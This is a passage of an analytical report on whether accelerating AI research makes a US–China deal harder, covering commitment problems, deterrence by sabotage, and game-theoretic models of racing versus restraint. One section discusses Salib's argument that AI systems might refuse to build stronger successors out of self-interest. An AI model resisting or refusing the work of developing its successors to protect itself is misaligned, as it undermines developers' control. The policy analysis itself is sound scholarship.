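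A long lead can also make a country more cautious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both are most tempted to race when they are almost level. When one is well ahead and fears a catastrophe enough, it pauses, because it expects to win anyway. The other may then race, because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. A leader can therefore want limits, but a deal can still fail because the state behind will not keep to it.

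### Why promises made before takeoff are hard to believe

Even if the two governments found terms that both preferred to a race, the commitment problem could prevent a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) explains how this can happen between rational states that understand each other's motives perfectly. Because war harms both sides, some settlement always exists that both would prefer to fighting. But no authority above the states can enforce that settlement once the balance of power has changed.

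In Fearon's model, state A makes a demand in every period, and state B either accepts it or fights. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ now. It rises to p₂ in the next period and stays there. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would give up to avoid a war. A can let B have everything at stake in the present period, but it cannot bind itself to be generous later. B therefore attacks now if

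δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is B's cost of fighting and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the states value the next period compared with this one. The left side is large when A's power is about to jump. B need not expect an invasion. Fearon's point is that B fears "the peace it will have to accept" once A has grown stronger.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism explains several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, within a single period, than the two sides would save by avoiding a fight. Suppose fighting destroys a fraction k of whatever is in dispute, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by s. If both states care enough about the future, no bargain holds when

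s(1 − k) > k

If fighting destroys 20% of the value, a shift of more than 25 percentage points rules out a bargain. If it destroys half or more, no shift can rule one out, because a shift cannot exceed 100 percentage points. This is somewhat reassuring in the case of nuclear powers, since a war between them could easily destroy that much.

However, Powell's mechanism also covers coups and other costly ways of securing a share, and an AI race could work similarly. If racing now carried a 10% chance of destroying everything, a state that expected its chance of winning to fall by just over 11 points would still do better to race than to accept promises that its rival could later break.

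The two governments might agree just before takeoff that the leader will continue its research, respect its rival's sovereignty and share the benefits. If power were going to shift by five points a year for ten years, the leader could offer a series of small concessions and would still have reason to honour each one. An intelligence explosion could compress the whole 50-point shift into less time than a round of negotiations takes. The rival would then have to decide everything at the start, based on a promise that the leader might no longer need to keep by the following year.

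The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI. Its author thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage, which would put it beyond the reach of sanctions. But the author thinks rivals could accept this, and would find a share of the resulting wealth very attractive, if the winner could guarantee not to use its power against them.

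Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might give such a guarantee and finds two difficulties. Penalties that look severe today, such as losing a large sum of money, might be trivial to a country that AI had made enormously richer. Intentions can also change, because a new government takes office or because the same leaders become more ambitious once they can get more. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States benefited. Patell and Guest think a promise would be easier to believe if other countries doubted that a decisive advantage was possible, or expected it to be temporary.

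### The reward for cheating

As long as both countries comply with a halt, neither grows stronger, which avoids the problem of the winner's promises. But one of them could restart in secret. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. States often cooperate because they expect retaliation if they cheat, but that doesn't deter a gunslinger who can kill his opponent with the first shot.

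Acceleration makes each month of undetected cheating more valuable. Suppose the two countries halt when they are level, and one then secretly follows the curve used above. It would be 9 months of progress ahead after six months, 28 after a year and 70 after 18 months. At today's steady pace, its lead would be 6, 12 and 18 months. A hidden project would probably have less compute and move more slowly than this, and inspectors might find it. But Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous" in a passage that Goldstein quotes.

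Aschenbrenner contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. Under a limit on frontier AI, a country could gain a lot by cheating if a lead of a few months were decisive. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to rule out every peaceful bargain. He thought it more often makes other disputes harder to settle, so Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI being an unusually extreme case.

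Inspections do not entirely remove the problem. *Strategic Preemption* finds that verification slows the race while AGI is in development but makes the final breakout stage less stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in controls on their use, also warns that states could suddenly defect from an agreement that relies only on verification. But a state that leaves a treaty brings back the dangers the treaty reduced, so the more an agreement lowers the chance of a catastrophe, the more each side loses by leaving it. This will deter a government that fears losing control of its own AI, but not one that fears only its rival's AI.

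### The argument for keeping a lead

If treaties cannot hold, one country might still make AI safer by getting far enough ahead to slow down on its own. Aschenbrenner recommends this strategy for the United States and its allies. A two-month lead would leave them no time to spare, but with a two-year lead they could give up part of it for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or by moving much of their compute to safety research. He therefore wants American AI companies to improve their security urgently, before China can steal their algorithms or a finished automated researcher.

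The calculation above supports his emphasis on calendar time. If a leader with a six-month lead pauses for six months, its rival catches up, even if the lead was worth 42 months of progress. Faster research makes the lead more valuable but doesn't give the leader more time to work on safety.

Aschenbrenner wants a deal eventually. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. But by Fearon's reasoning, an American promise of non-interference would be hardest to believe at that point. China might accept because it had no better option, or it might attack earlier to avoid being in that position. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without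 provoking a preventive war, and would then treat a safety regime as an important goal. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

American officials describe AI development as a race. The White House called its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and report that the administration cites the risk of falling behind competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. But its policy has been less consistent than its language, and it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, for instance by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 to China under certain conditions.

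The argument is older than today's models. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote in 2010 about discussing an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. Their consensus was that the government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

In 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made the same point about a proposed ban on superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, it cited a plan by the Chinese company Alibaba to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence, and warned that the United States would hand China "an enormous advantage" by stopping alone. This is a good reason not to stop alone, but it leaves open what the United States should do if China were willing to stop too.

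### Why a leader might bargain early

The case against a deal is weaker when the leading country is unsure it will stay ahead. Aschenbrenner's own account includes reasons for American leaders to doubt that they will. China could steal the technology, and it has built roughly as much electricity capacity in the past decade as the United States has in total. A country willing to take more risks could also get through an intelligence explosion faster.

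Suppose the United States could agree today on terms that gave it 70% of the future benefits of AI. Waiting a year would get it 90% if its lead holds but only 50% if China catches up. On average, waiting is better if the lead has more than a 50% chance of holding. Suppose the extra year of racing also carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing to divide. The lead then needs about a 69% chance of holding, and a government that dislikes risk would want better odds. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a leader can rationally settle for less than it expects to get by winning.

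Roussel and colleagues similarly find in their model that certainty about whether a state can build superintelligence encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither side can be sure of winning. An intelligence explosion already under way would remove much of that uncertainty. Forethought argues that the winner would have no incentive to share, which also favours early talks, since the leader can believably offer to share only while it still has something to fear.

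A leader could make its offer more convincing by giving up some of its strength in advance. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to do this if doing so would prevent an attack, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. In an AI agreement, the leader might transfer chips or research, or let its rival catch up before a common limit took effect. These terms resemble those in Plan A that Friedman expects Washington to refuse.

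## The case that speed will not decide the matter

The cases for and against a deal both assume that AI progress may soon become explosive, and that whoever leads it could gain power over everyone else. If either assumption is wrong, the pace of AI research matters much less to whether governments reach an agreement. Some analysts accept both assumptions but expect rivals to hold each other back by threatening sabotage, with or without a treaty.

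### Doubts about an explosion

Rendall and colleagues say that the philosopher David Thorstad's 2025 paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, may be one of the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Ord focuses more on the time each round of improvement takes than on diminishing returns or limited compute.

Ord discusses a simple model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster, so each doubling of speed halves the time until the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the total time in years is

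2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

and the model predicts infinite speed after four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years, but after that the speed doubles every three months for as long as improvement lasts. Nothing becomes infinite, yet computers get 16 times faster every year, compared with about 1.4 times at the original rate.

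Ord thinks a floor of this kind is likely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, and improving a model's initial training takes months. An AI system can take just seconds to improve the software around a model, but that software accounts for only a small part of the model's capability. Ord finds it plausible that growth will speed up while automation shortens each round, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and eventually level off. It might level off early in fields without automatic ways to check answers, because much recent progress has relied on such checks.

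None of this makes rapid progress safe. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. A government also could not easily tell whether progress was heading for an explosion, because measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule one out without strong assumptions about how growth will continue. Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long each round of improvement takes.

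If progress stayed close to today's pace, a six-month lead would amount to only six months of progress at about the current rate. The leader would have less to gain from racing, and its rival would have less to fear from losing. Slow progress would therefore weaken the arguments on both sides, and ordinary politics and economic interests would matter more.

### Whether AI systems would resist improvement

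*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that progress may be slower because an AI system would have reason not to improve itself. Salib, a law professor, argues that a stronger successor would threaten the system that built it for the same reasons that advanced AI threatens people. Most accounts assume instead that an AI system with a goal would make itself more capable, since capability helps with almost any goal.

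An AI system that maximises the number of paper clips it produces might build a more capable successor and give it a copy of the same goal. The successor's goal would then count only the clips that the successor itself makes. The two would compete for steel, and the successor would make the most clips by eliminating its builder. Salib argues that an AI system would face similar difficulties even if it rewrote its own code.

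Much depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: improving an AI system, recognising the danger of doing so, and making the improved system share the original's goals. Salib expects systems of roughly human ability to recognise the danger before they can remove it, so he predicts that progress will stall for a time near that level, "at least if AIs have their way". He also thinks AI systems could avoid an arms race among themselves more easily than people can, and cites research in algorithmic game theory.

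The condition in that prediction may not be met, because companies decide whether to train the next model. Salib accepts that people might build superintelligence without help from AI. AI systems have shown little sign of resistance so far. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, including code for developing its successors. But Claude works on tasks that people assign, so this is weak evidence of what a more independent system would do. If AI systems started refusing to build their successors, governments might see that as evidence that people were losing control of AI, which could alarm governments as much as an intelligence explosion would.

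### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers about these questions for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for nonprofits.

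Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. At least 11 must therefore have both named the risk and raised doubts, so researchers can doubt explosive growth and still worry about automation.

Eleven interviewees mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they depend on investors.

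The sample cannot show how common these views are. The researchers recruited ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts, and the interviews took place before Anthropic and OpenAI reported the automation figures of 2026. There is even less evidence about China. One professor from China said that people there thought an explosion was years away, and that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented". If Chinese leaders agree, fear of an explosion and hope of winning one will have little effect on their policy.

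### Whether a lead would overturn the military balance

Fearon's account of the commitment problem supports much of the case against a deal, but he doubts that advanced AI would shift power as much as that case requires. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that a country with nuclear weapons can still destroy some of an invader's cities, however advanced the invader's AI is.

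To escape that threat, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go as planned in an operation nobody could test beforehand. If an attack had 5,000 independent steps, each 99.99% reliable, the whole attack would succeed only about 61% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and backups would improve the odds, but few leaders would risk their cities on such an estimate.

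The rival could also make the attacker's task harder. It could deploy decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or choose its lines of attack at random so that no AI could predict them. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Russia already seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly in response to American missile defence.

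Fearon uses North Korea to show that greater wealth does not overcome nuclear deterrence. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, an AI-driven boom would not let either the United States or China conquer the other. Fearon concludes that fear of coming second does not justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

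If Fearon is right, two countries that can still destroy each other's cities should expect a smaller shift in power from an AI race, so the commitment problem is much milder than his earlier theory might suggest. They would find a deal easier to keep, but they would also need it less.

Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and he does see a common interest in an agreement to prevent that. He thinks the leading AI powers might cooperate as the United States and the Soviet Union did to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, although AI's many legitimate uses would make control much harder.

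His argument leaves out one of the main reasons for a deal, the risk that a country loses control of its AI. A nuclear arsenal would not protect against that risk, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten global security by acting on their own. Rendall and colleagues also criticise him for seeming to discount superintelligence because nobody can define it usefully in advance. They point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

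Countermeasures take time as well. If AI research sped up tenfold, an attacker might develop a new way of tracking submarines before its rival had adapted. The attacker would still have to build and deploy the equipment, and Fearon expects factories and military organisations to slow this down. But leaders might act before finding out whether he was right. Rendall and his co-authors warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

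### Theft and catching up

A lead might also be short. Brundage, a contributor to the same volume as Fearon, wrote in 2025 that weak security would keep other states close behind the United States, with compute as their main constraint. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that a state might still be able to steal models well into an intelligence explosion, in which case no large gap would open.

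A country that steals an automated researcher still needs chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it could run only a tenth as many copies. Theft is therefore most useful to a country that already has many data centres.

Easy copying reduces the value of winning the race but does not make an agreement much easier to reach. A government that expects to catch up by stealing a rival's work has little reason to accept limits, and the rival has more reason to keep that work secret. In the long run, better algorithms might let many other countries or groups build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, an agreement between the United States and China would not be enough.

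### Whether faster progress could reduce uncertainty

In another chapter, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a quick, visible transition to AGI could be safer than a slow one. She thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how capable their rivals' systems are or how those rivals intend to use them, and so assume the worst. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

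She also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival might interpret a blockade or a new weapon, and so avoid escalating by mistake. Each country could keep its own system, as long as the countries shared some methods for testing their systems and reporting the results.

Kreps's argument depends on transparency at least as much as on speed. She assumes that governments and rival companies can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. Open development would reduce uncertainty even if it were slow, and fast development in secret would increase it. Kreps accepts that a state might gain by hiding its progress while others reveal theirs. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep for internal use any models that could accelerate AI research, and only a fifth expected companies to release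 them publicly.

Brundage thinks competition pushes developers in the wrong direction. In 2023, frontier companies sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy saying it might relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. Kreps thought the technology she was writing about was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave time to agree on what to disclose. Brundage expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The automation companies reported in 2026 fits his timetable better than hers.

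### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think states could restrain each other without first agreeing on a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they predict that rivals will disable any project that seems likely to give one country a decisive advantage. Rivals would have reason to stop the project whether or not that country could control its superintelligence. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

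A rival would start with espionage. It could then move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, and after that to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants. The last steps would be missile strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities. The authors think the earlier steps would usually be enough, because training runs are unpredictable even without interference and a developer might not notice tampering.

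The threat will last only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, and to build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Their proposal is almost the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice to tighten security and protect an American lead. It also requires companies to keep models away from terrorists while leaving their projects open to interference by hostile states.

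### Detection

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence can be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Spies, like inspectors, may struggle to tell automated AI research from ordinary work for customers. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early.

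Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, with or without a policy of deterrence. They hope the threat of sabotage would give countries a reason to accept inspections, since a state that proved its data centre was harmless would be less likely to have it sabotaged.

Rivals also need time to react. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Chan and colleagues estimate that reaching ten times today's pace would take 17 months, which would leave a rival time for sabotage if it noticed early.

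### Red lines

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states treat fully automated AI research as the point at which sabotage becomes justified. It describes 10,000 copies of an AI system working together, each 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But companies automate their research gradually, and Delaney points out that a state could keep expanding its compute and training runs in small steps, none alarming enough to provoke an attack.

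A more exact rule would be easier to enforce but might not cover the real danger. One person interviewed by Field and colleagues said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the risk of an intelligence explosion. For instance, a company could stay below a set benchmark score while automating work that the benchmark does not measure.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. A rival could also use small acts of sabotage to warn a state that it was approaching a limit. But such warnings work only if the state recognises the sabotage and correctly guesses its purpose, which is difficult if the attacker has disguised it as an ordinary training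 failure.

### Credibility

Rehman and his co-authors doubt that the threat would stop a determined state. A country that gives up its project loses the project, and one that suffers sabotage loses much the same thing. Suppose success is worth b, rivals have a probability q of destroying the project, and their attack would cause additional harm h. Leaving aside the risk of a catastrophe, and counting the value of stopping as zero, the country does better to continue if

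(1 − q)b > qh

If h is zero, continuing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If sabotage works 80% of the time, h has to exceed a quarter of the prize before the threat deters anyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors allow for threats against targets unrelated to AI. Such threats would increase h, but they would also turn a dispute over data centres into a wider military confrontation.

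*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the three critics, objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks might do enough damage at less risk. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if better security ruled out cyberattacks and other covert methods, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable.

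Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of attack would be useful even if it failed to stop a race. A state that wanted to keep racing would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and might choose safer methods than full automation to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused both negotiations and inspections, its rivals would have clearer evidence of what it intended.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three parts and estimates the chance of each, taking the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives

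0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

or about one chance in four that threats or attacks would substantially slow AI development. These are one analyst's judgements, and the first depends on the question that Fearon raises. If nuclear weapons would still protect China, it has much less reason to attack American data centres, unless it fears that the United States will lose control of its AI.

### The risk of preventive attack

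Sabotage could also lead to the war it was supposed to prevent. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash for the research organisation RAND, examines what might tempt a state to attack before its rival obtains AGI. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, the paper finds that the race could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

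Evidence that persuades leaders to negotiate could also persuade them to attack. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a conflict over Taiwan, which produces many of the world's advanced chips, could make attacks on AI infrastructure easier to contemplate.

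Other countries have their own reasons to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could no longer disrupt or steal its rivals' work. An agreement between the United States and China would not reassure Russia if the agreement let both countries keep pulling ahead.

### A substitute for a deal or a way to reach one

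Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would prohibit, and because nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. They believe states will break such treaties unless threatened with force. In its simplest form, the standoff they describe would replace a deal, and each government would slow down because it expected its rivals to attack if it did not.

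The standoff is not intended to last for decades. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes inspections and joint off-switches that would let several countries halt a project together. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a path to enforceable agreements, because states that already fear sabotage have a reason to agree on what is allowed and prove they are complying. Sabotage is also meant to solve the enforcement problem that Shulman and Armstrong raised, by stopping a country before it completes an intelligence explosion.

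Delaney also expects threats to work better as part of a bargain. If China attacked American projects while expanding its own, the United States would probably retaliate. If China offered to slow down too, American leaders could accept without simply giving in. Both countries would then need a reliable way to check for secret projects, or each would be tempted to abandon the agreement before the other did.

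Speed still matters to this approach. If progress were too fast, rivals would not have time to notice a dangerous project and stop it. If it were too slow, no country would gain a large enough lead to justify the risk of sabotage. Deterrence is therefore most plausible between these extremes. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months or years would probably give China time to respond.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, however AI development proceeds. Their policy is not meant to win the race or slow it, and the United States could begin without China's consent. But better protection for data centres, if the policy included it, would weaken the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors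 rely on.

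## When racing and restraint are each rational

Whether a government does better by racing or holding back depends on how large it thinks the prize is, how dangerous it thinks the technology is, and what it expects its rival to do. Game models represent each of these with a number. The numbers are mostly invented, but the models show at what values one kind of situation turns into another, and therefore how faster AI research could change what a government wants.

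### A game with one unknown

At a meeting on recursive self-improvement in October 2026, some participants compared the decision to start it to a prisoner's dilemma, but others thought the comparison was wrong. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) examines the comparison using a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. Each player gains a benefit of 1 from starting its own project and nothing from the other's. Each project also causes expected damage d (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability), which both players suffer equally. Conitzer calls this damage r, but this report already uses r for returns to research effort.

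Suppose that the damage from two projects adds up. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 1 − 2d, 1 − 2d | 1 − d, −d |
| A holds back | −d, 1 − d | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 − d by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 − 2d by racing and −d by holding back. Racing improves A's payoff by 1 − d whatever B does, so A should race whenever d is below 1. But if both race, each gets 1 − 2d, which is worse than mutual restraint when d is above 1/2.

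Conitzer works through three values of d. Because the game is symmetric, one side's payoffs are enough to describe it:

| What the two sides do | d = 1/4 | d = 3/4 | d = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 |
| This side races alone | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| This side holds back alone | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At d = 1/4, both sides race and both are better off. At d = 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and each gets −1/2 when each could have had 0. At d = 3/2, racing hurts even the side that races, so each holds back without a promise from the other. An enforceable deal is therefore most valuable when d is between 1/2 and 1. Conitzer says most people at the meeting would have put d well above 3/2.

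### When one project is as dangerous as two

The damage might not add up. Perhaps recursive self-improvement always ends in disaster, or never does, and nobody knows which. A second project would then add no danger to the first. With d = 3/2, the payoffs become:

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A races | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| A holds back | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

Now A should hold back if B does, because 0 is better than −1/2, and race if B races, because −1/2 is better than −3/2. This is a stag hunt. In general, racing alone yields 1 − d, so restraint is the best reply to restraint when d exceeds 1. If B is racing, A always gains 1 by racing too, since the danger exists either way. There is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because whenever d is below 1, both sides are better off if both race than if both hold back.

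Conitzer compares this game to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and a single candle could burn down the whole house. Neither would light one if living there alone, but if one neighbour does, the other may as well enjoy candles too. Conitzer thinks people would only drift into such an absurd situation. The neighbours may have got used to lighting tiny, harmless candles and kept doing so when only large ones were on sale. AI developers may likewise have got used to pushing ahead when systems were weaker, and be continuing that habit with recursive self-improvement.

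Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. Suppose a second project adds a fraction f of the damage done by the first. If its rival is racing, a side then gains 1 − fd by racing too. If f is 1/2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for d between 2/3 and 1 and a stag hunt for d between 1 and 2. Above 2, each side holds back whatever the other does. As the dangers overlap more, f shrinks, and the range of d in which restraint depends on trust widens.

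### Adding the loss from falling behind

Conitzer sets the effect of a rival's success at zero, apart from the shared damage. Advocates of racing worry most about exactly that effect. As an illustration, the additive game can include a prize b for racing and a loss l for a side that holds back while its rival races:

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A races | b − 2d, b − 2d | b − d, −l − d |
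| A holds back | −l − d, b − d | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A compares b − d with 0, so restraint is the best reply when d exceeds b. If B races, A compares b − 2d with −l − d, so racing remains the best reply until d exceeds b + l. This gives four ranges:

| Expected damage | Result |
|---|---|
| d below b/2 | Both race, and both gain |
| d between b/2 and b | Prisoner's dilemma |
| d between b and b + l | Stag hunt |
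| d above b + l | Each side holds back whatever the other does |

A larger l does not turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes a stag hunt harder to get through safely. Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold back. Racing changes A's expected payoff by b − d + (1 − q)l, so A should hold back only if

q > 1 − (d − b)/l

With b = 4, l = 2 and d = 5, A needs to be more than 50% sure that B will show restraint. If l rises to 10 and nothing else changes, A needs to be more than 90% sure, and would probably want inspections to be that confident.

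A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also finds that the fear of losing does not move this boundary. In its model, only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, and nothing happens if neither side builds. If winning is worth W and a catastrophe costs D, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the probability of catastrophe passes

W / (W + D)

The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

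### Two ways acceleration could change the game

Faster AI research could raise b, l and d together, so its effect on a deal depends on which of the three rises fastest in the minds of leaders. Both cases below begin from the same stag hunt:

| | b | l | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before acceleration | 4 | 2 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| Fear of catastrophe grows fastest | 6 | 4 | 12 | Each side holds back whatever the other does |
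| Hope of winning grows fastest | 12 | 8 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |

When fear grows fastest, d rises above 10, the value of b + l, and neither side wants to race even if the other does. When hope grows fastest, d doubles but the prize, b, triples. A side that races against a restrained rival then gains 2, where before it lost 1, so mutual restraint would need enforcement.

A leader who had watched a developer lose control of its AI might be closer to the fearful case, while one who had watched AI design a better missile defence might be closer to the hopeful case. Only the order of the figures matters here, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn about their own payoff tables.

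### RAND's race to AGI

In these games, mutual restraint means nobody builds the technology. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume instead that one of two countries will certainly build AGI first. Each country chooses whether to keep a baseline pace or to accelerate and give less attention to risk. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below 50%. Both countries suffer an expected cost if either accelerates, and both know all the payoffs.

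Call that shared cost d, and let b + l be the gap between coming first and coming second. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(b + l) > d

When d exceeds the left side, the game becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the structure of a stag hunt.

Suppose b = 4, l = 2 and x = 0.3. The left side is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so mutual caution is stable if the shared cost d exceeds 1.2. In the extended version of Conitzer's game, with the same prize and loss, d had to exceed 4. The threshold is lower here because a country that breaks a slowdown only improves its odds in a race that continues anyway, while one that breaks a halt gains a prize that nobody else would have had. On these assumptions, two rivals could keep to a slowdown even if they would abandon a complete halt.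 But the model includes no catastrophe cost at the baseline pace. If a slowdown left most of the danger in place, d would be much smaller and the slowdown would be harder to sustain.

The fear of falling behind (l) also matters more here. Because somebody will build AGI, a larger l increases the reward for accelerating and can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues then let the race run over many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody reaches AGI, in which case both countries collect some benefit from their progress so far. Let g be the amount by which a country's benefit per round under mutual caution exceeds what it would get by accelerating alone. If each country chooses a pace and sticks to it, mutual caution is stable when

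g > ((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(b + l) − d]

Faster AI research lowers p. Suppose the expression in square brackets is 10, so that the final prize favours racing. For caution to be rational, g has to be more than about 1.1 if the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, and more than 10 if the chance is 50%. When the expression is −10, because the shared danger outweighs the prize, a higher chance of AGI instead makes caution easier to sustain. Caution is then rational if accelerating alone yields less than about 1.1 more per round at a 10% chance, or less than 10 more at 50%. The closer AGI is, the less governments care about ordinary gains in each round, and the more their choice depends on how they weigh the final prize against the danger.

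### Teams that trade safety for speed

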